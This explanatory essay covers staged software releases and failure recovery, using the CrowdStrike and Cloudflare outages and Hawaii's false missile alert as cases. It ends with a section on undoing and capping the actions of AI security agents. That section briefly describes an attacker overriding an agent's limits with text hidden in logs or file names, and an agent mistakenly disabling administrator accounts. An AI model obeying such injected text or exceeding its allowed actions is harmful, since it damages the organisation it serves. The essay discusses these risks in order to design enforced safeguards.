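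CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online by 29 July, compared with the week before the update. This percentage seems to include sensors that never crashed, so it doesn't measure the share of crashed machines that had recovered.

#### What has changed since

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it, and began testing every new rule inside the program that interprets it. The company now releases new rules to successively larger groups of machines, called "rings". After each ring, it waits and checks for crashes or a surge in false alarms before continuing. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, the sensor can also detect repeated crashes and automatically put the system into a safe mode. That should remove much of the manual work, but if safe mode weakens detection, an attacker will have a reason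 to cause crashes.

Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that security vendors in the company's partner programme must now release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also announces quick machine recovery, which lets Microsoft send a repair to computers that can't start. Microsoft planned to turn this on by default for home users but leave the choice to administrators on professional and enterprise editions, so large organisations, which bore the worst of the 2024 outage, benefit only if their administrators enable it.

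A deeper change would be to move security software out of the kernel so that Windows could restart it after a crash. Microsoft promised a private preview of the necessary tools for July 2025, but CIO Dive reports that the project is still at an early stage and may take years.

The move would also reduce protection somewhat. A kernel driver can stop a suspicious program before it does anything, while software outside the kernel detects the program only after it has started. Malware can also tamper more easily with security software that has no more privileges than the malware itself. An executive at ESET, one of the vendors involved, expects some functions to stay in the kernel.

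### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program). Attackers change their methods quickly, so every few minutes Cloudflare sends every machine on the network a file listing the features, or traits, the model should consider.

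Cloudflare (2025) published its account of the outage on the day it happened, 18 November. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file then began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software stopped with an error instead of rejecting the file. (The post says that the file doubled, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 would be more than a tripling.)

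Visitors to many websites saw error pages. On an older version of the software, requests went through but every one received a score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots blocked many legitimate visitors. The software had no separate way to represent a missing score, so when the model broke, all traffic looked like bots. NORAD's filler messages had a similar weakness in 1980.

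#### Why it took three hours

The main disruption lasted from about 11:28 until 14:30, though the post elsewhere gives 11:20 as the start. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, so most of the delay was in finding the cause. After engineers stopped distributing new files, they restored normal service for most customers in six minutes.

The fault was harder to diagnose because engineers were updating the database a part at a time. The query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part it used, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. This looked more like an attack than a software fault. Cloudflare's status page runs on another company's equipment, but it happened to fail at the same time, which strengthened the suspicion of an attack.

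The engineers had introduced the database change in stages, but the file it produced went everywhere at once. Staging a change does little to limit the damage if its effects can still spread instantly.

#### A second outage, in December

On 5 December, Cloudflare was increasing the amount of data its filter inspected, to protect customers against a serious new flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Engineers released that change gradually, but when an internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount of data, they turned the tool off through a system that changed every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

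Cloudflare used a "killswitch", a control for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. Nobody had used it on this type of rule before, and doing so exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The newer version of the software, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug. Running both versions contained the failure, although Cloudflare had not planned this as a safeguard.

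The React flaw was urgent, but the second change only turned off a test tool, so releasing it gradually would not have delayed anyone's protection.

#### The "fail small" programme

Before these outages, a configuration change reached 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (1 May 2026) announced that the company had completed a programme to prevent similar failures. Teams whose products handle customer traffic now release configuration changes gradually, and a tool called Snapstone checks the network's health and reverses changes that cause problems.

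If a new file is unreadable, the software is supposed to keep using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale", but an old bot model may miss new bots. If no old file is available, the bot service fails open.

The company has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes reach free customers first and the most critical customers last. This makes a faulty change less harmful to the company's largest clients, but free customers end up testing changes for everyone else.

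Cloudflare created backup access to 18 important services so that its engineers could make repairs. During the November outage, most customers who tried to log in to its control panel could not, because the login page depended on a service that had failed. The company's engineers had a similar problem because they protected their tools with Cloudflare's products. More than 200 engineers practised using the backup routes on 7 April 2026.

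Cloudflare predicts that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This prediction depends on the fault appearing early in the release.

### The arithmetic of staged release

Suppose an update goes to *N* machines at a steady rate over a period *D*, and staff need a time *T* to notice a fault and stop the release. If the fault harms every machine it reaches, the number harmed is

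*N* × *T* / *D*

as long as *T* is shorter than *D*. Otherwise, the update reaches every machine before anyone can stop it. Doubling the length of the release has the same effect as halving the time it takes to stop.

The table applies this to ten million machines. Cloudflare took about 25 minutes to reverse its December change, and CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its file.

| Length of release | Harmed if stopped in 5 minutes | In 25 minutes | In 78 minutes |
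|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 hours | 417,000 | 2,080,000 | 6,500,000 |
| 1 day | 35,000 | 174,000 | 542,000 |
| 1 week | 5,000 | 25,000 | 77,000 |

A change Cloudflare made in December reached its whole network in one minute, and the alarm went off two minutes later. A faster alarm would have shortened the resulting outage but could hardly have limited its spread.

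Companies usually release an update to a small group and pause. If the pause is longer than *T*, the harm stays within that group. With ten million machines and a first group of 1%, a fault like CrowdStrike's would crash 100,000 machines.

A small first group can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected machine, while a group of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The group also has to resemble the rest of the machines. A vendor that tests updates only on its employees' laptops will learn little about how those updates will work on hospital equipment.

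Some faults stay hidden no matter how long the pause lasts. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's sensor came with code that the company had released in stages months earlier. The mismatch caused no crashes during that release because no rule yet used the 21st field.

#### The cost of waiting

While an update spreads slowly, attackers can exploit the machines that don't yet have it. CrowdStrike's customers can now postpone updates, but heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that a sensor that gets its rules later also recognises new attacks later.

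With a steady release over *D* hours, a machine waits *D*/2 hours on average. Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty, staff need an hour to stop a faulty release, a crashed machine costs 1 unit and a compromised one costs 10. If a share *a* of unprotected machines is attacked successfully each hour, the expected loss per machine is

5*aD* + 0.001 / *D*

for releases of an hour or longer. The first part is the loss from attacks and the second is the loss from a faulty update. The total is lowest when *D* is the square root of 0.0002/*a*. The table gives the expected loss across ten million machines.

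| Unprotected machines compromised per day | Release at once | Over 7 hours | Over 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,440 | 290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,890 | 15,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 147,000 | 1,500,000 |

The vendor should take about three days to release an update when the attack is rare, but release it at once when the attack is spreading quickly, accepting the risk that the update is faulty. Any fixed schedule is therefore wrong for some updates.

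These averages understate the danger of releasing an update to every machine at once. The average loss of 10,000 machines comes from a one-in-1,000 chance that all ten million crash together. Simultaneous crashes are probably worse than the same number of separate ones, because hospitals can't send patients to neighbouring hospitals whose computers have also failed, and technicians can't repair every machine at the same time. A vendor could reduce the risks from both a mass crash and the attack by sending an urgent update first to the machines most exposed to the attack, and more slowly to the others.

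### Withdrawing a false warning

Once people have read a false public warning, the only remedy is to send a correction. Hawaii took 38 minutes to send one after its false missile alert on 13 January 2018.

That morning the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency held a missile drill. Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018) reports that a supervisor played a recorded script and that one employee mistook the drill for a real emergency, although his colleagues understood it was an exercise. At 8:07 he sent phones and broadcasters across the state an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, with instructions to seek shelter and the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

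The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated the false alert. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* explains that one person could send the alert alone because the agency that sent it did not require a second officer to confirm it. The drill also lacked proper supervision.

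The agency knew almost immediately that the alert was false. It told the governor at 8:09, according to MPR News (2018), and the military command responsible for warning the state of missiles quickly verified that there was no threat. The public learned much more slowly:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The agency sends the false alert |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
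| 8:24 | The governor, who had not known his Twitter password, repeats it |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones and broadcasters |

Anyone who was sheltering and not reading social media had to wait for the last of these messages. Many people tried to telephone for information, but NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* says that emergency lines were congested and many calls failed to connect. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the US Senate on the FCC's behalf that the delay had made the panic worse.

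The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. The agency that sent the alert had planned how to send a warning but not how to withdraw one, so its staff had to work out the procedure and the wording while people were hiding in their homes. The agency later required two officers to approve each alert and prepared a correction in advance. The FCC also advised emergency agencies to leave "this is not a drill" out of their exercises.

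Requiring a second approval slows down real warnings, which matters when a missile may arrive within half an hour. Preparing a correction in advance adds almost no delay. The correction still needs safeguards, because cancelling a true missile warning would be worse than sending a false one. The agency should need confirmation from the military before it sends the correction, but the text should already be written.

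### Whether a correction preserves trust

We can't tell from the Hawaii case whether a prompt and honest correction would preserve trust, though it seems obvious that it would. No similar population received a false missile alert and a quick correction, so we can't separate the loss of confidence caused by the delay from the loss caused by the alert itself.

Experiments offer some support for explaining errors. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. This agrees with Lee and See's view that trust can rest on more than a system's record.

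However, the explanation also increased trust when the aid did not deserve it. A company that explains a failure well may keep customers' trust without fixing anything. The experiment used a simple aid, and the students risked little by believing the explanation, so the effect may differ for people who have just spent half an hour expecting to die.

CrowdStrike published a detailed explanation and seems to have kept much of its customers' trust. CRN's *How CrowdStrike Mastered The Comeback* quotes a sales executive at GuidePoint, who said many customers wanted to stay because CrowdStrike had saved them from attacks many times before. This is weak evidence that the explanation preserved trust. He works in sales, customers may stay because switching is expensive, and he attributed their wish to stay to the company's record.

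People who have learned that false alerts are corrected within minutes may wait for a correction before taking shelter. An agency could discourage this by telling people to act first and by explaining in the correction what went wrong, so that they don't treat the next alert as a similar mistake.

### Undoing an AI agent's actions

Buyers of AI agents for security work often ask for a way to undo the agent's actions. Many of these actions have an "undo" command, but it does not undo their consequences. The table lists some common responses to an attack.

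| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Remove the block | Lost orders or messages |
| Isolate a computer from the network | Reconnect it | Interrupted work, or harm to a patient if the computer ran medical equipment |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | Missed deadlines and failed automatic tasks |
| Quarantine a file | Return it to its place | Downtime in programs that needed it |
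| Revoke a password or key | Issue a new one | Every program that used the old one needs changing |
| Delete a file | Restore a backup, if there is one | Loss of changes since the backup |
| Wipe a computer | Reinstall it and restore its data | Loss of evidence about the intrusion |
| Send data to someone outside | Impossible | The recipient's copy |

An agent should normally prefer the action that is easier to reverse. Quarantining a suspicious file stops it from running just as deletion does, and the main drawback is the storage space it takes up. An organisation might let an agent block addresses and isolate office laptops by itself, require approval before it revokes keys, and give it no means of wiping computers.

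Reversing the damage also requires preparation. Before the agent changes an account, the system should record the account's permissions so that staff can restore exactly those. Staff also need a way to log in that the agent can't disable. If an agent mistakenly disables the administrators' accounts, nobody may be able to re-enable any account, much as Cloudflare's customers couldn't log in to change their settings.

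#### Limits that the agent cannot ignore

An organisation can give the agent a limit as an instruction or build the limit into the systems that carry out the agent's requests. A language model processes an instruction such as "never isolate more than 20 computers an hour" as text, along with everything else it reads, so it may misapply the instruction, and an attacker may be able to override it with text hidden in a log or file name. If the limit is built into the software that isolates computers, that software counts the requests and rejects any beyond 20 in an hour, regardless of what the agent has concluded.

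Cloudflare reached a similar conclusion about its human programmers, that "rules without enforcement are suggestions". AI reviewers now check all its code against a mandatory set of rules, and anything that seems to break them gets an extra manual review. AI reviewers can make mistakes, so a simple fixed limit is safer for an agent with dangerous powers.

The limits worth enforcing this way are those whose breach could do serious harm:

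- which systems the agent can change, and which it can only read
- how many machines or accounts it can affect in an hour
- which machines and accounts it can never touch, such as medical equipment and the administrators' backup accounts
- which actions need a person's approval

Instructions are enough for decisions such as how to word a report or which log to search first, where a mistake wastes some time.

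Suppose a faulty detection rule flags 2,000 of a company's 5,000 laptops, and the agent can disconnect one a second. Without a cap, it would disconnect all 2,000 in about 33 minutes, perhaps before anyone understood what was happening. With a cap of 20 an hour, it would disconnect 20 and then have to request help from staff. But if 200 laptops really were infected, the agent would leave 180 connected until someone raised the cap. The company should therefore have someone available at all hours who can raise it within minutes.

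Raising the cap automatically when the agent is confident would defeat the cap's purpose, since a faulty rule can make the agent very confident in a mistake. The cap should also cover all of the company's agents together. Otherwise, ten agents following the same faulty rule could isolate 200 laptops an hour.

A block or isolation could also expire after a few hours unless an analyst renews it. This would prevent a forgotten mistake from lasting for weeks, but an intruder could wait for the expiry. Expiry suits blocks on outside addresses, because attackers can easily change addresses anyway. For an isolated laptop, it would be safer to alert an analyst at the deadline than to reconnect the machine automatically.

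#### Recent automatic mistakes

Cloudflare has reported several automatic actions that did harm. In November 2025, customers' rules blocked legitimate visitors because of the zero scores. In December 2025, the killswitch disabled far more than the tool it was meant to turn off. On 22 January 2026, an automated error caused a router in Miami to leak routes, the announcements that tell other networks where to send traffic.

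These cases are relevant to AI agents because an agent would act through the same kinds of rules, switches and configuration systems. An agent that correctly decided to turn off a test tool in December would have caused the same outage as Cloudflare's engineers. No agent chose the action in any of these cases, however, so they are not evidence of how often agents make harmful decisions.

The killswitch also shows the risk of relying on an untested way of undoing an action. Before a SOC gives an agent permission to isolate laptops, it can have the agent isolate a few spare laptops of each type, then reconnect them using only the backup accounts and time the process. If a technician has to visit a machine to reconnect it, the cap should depend partly on the number of technicians.
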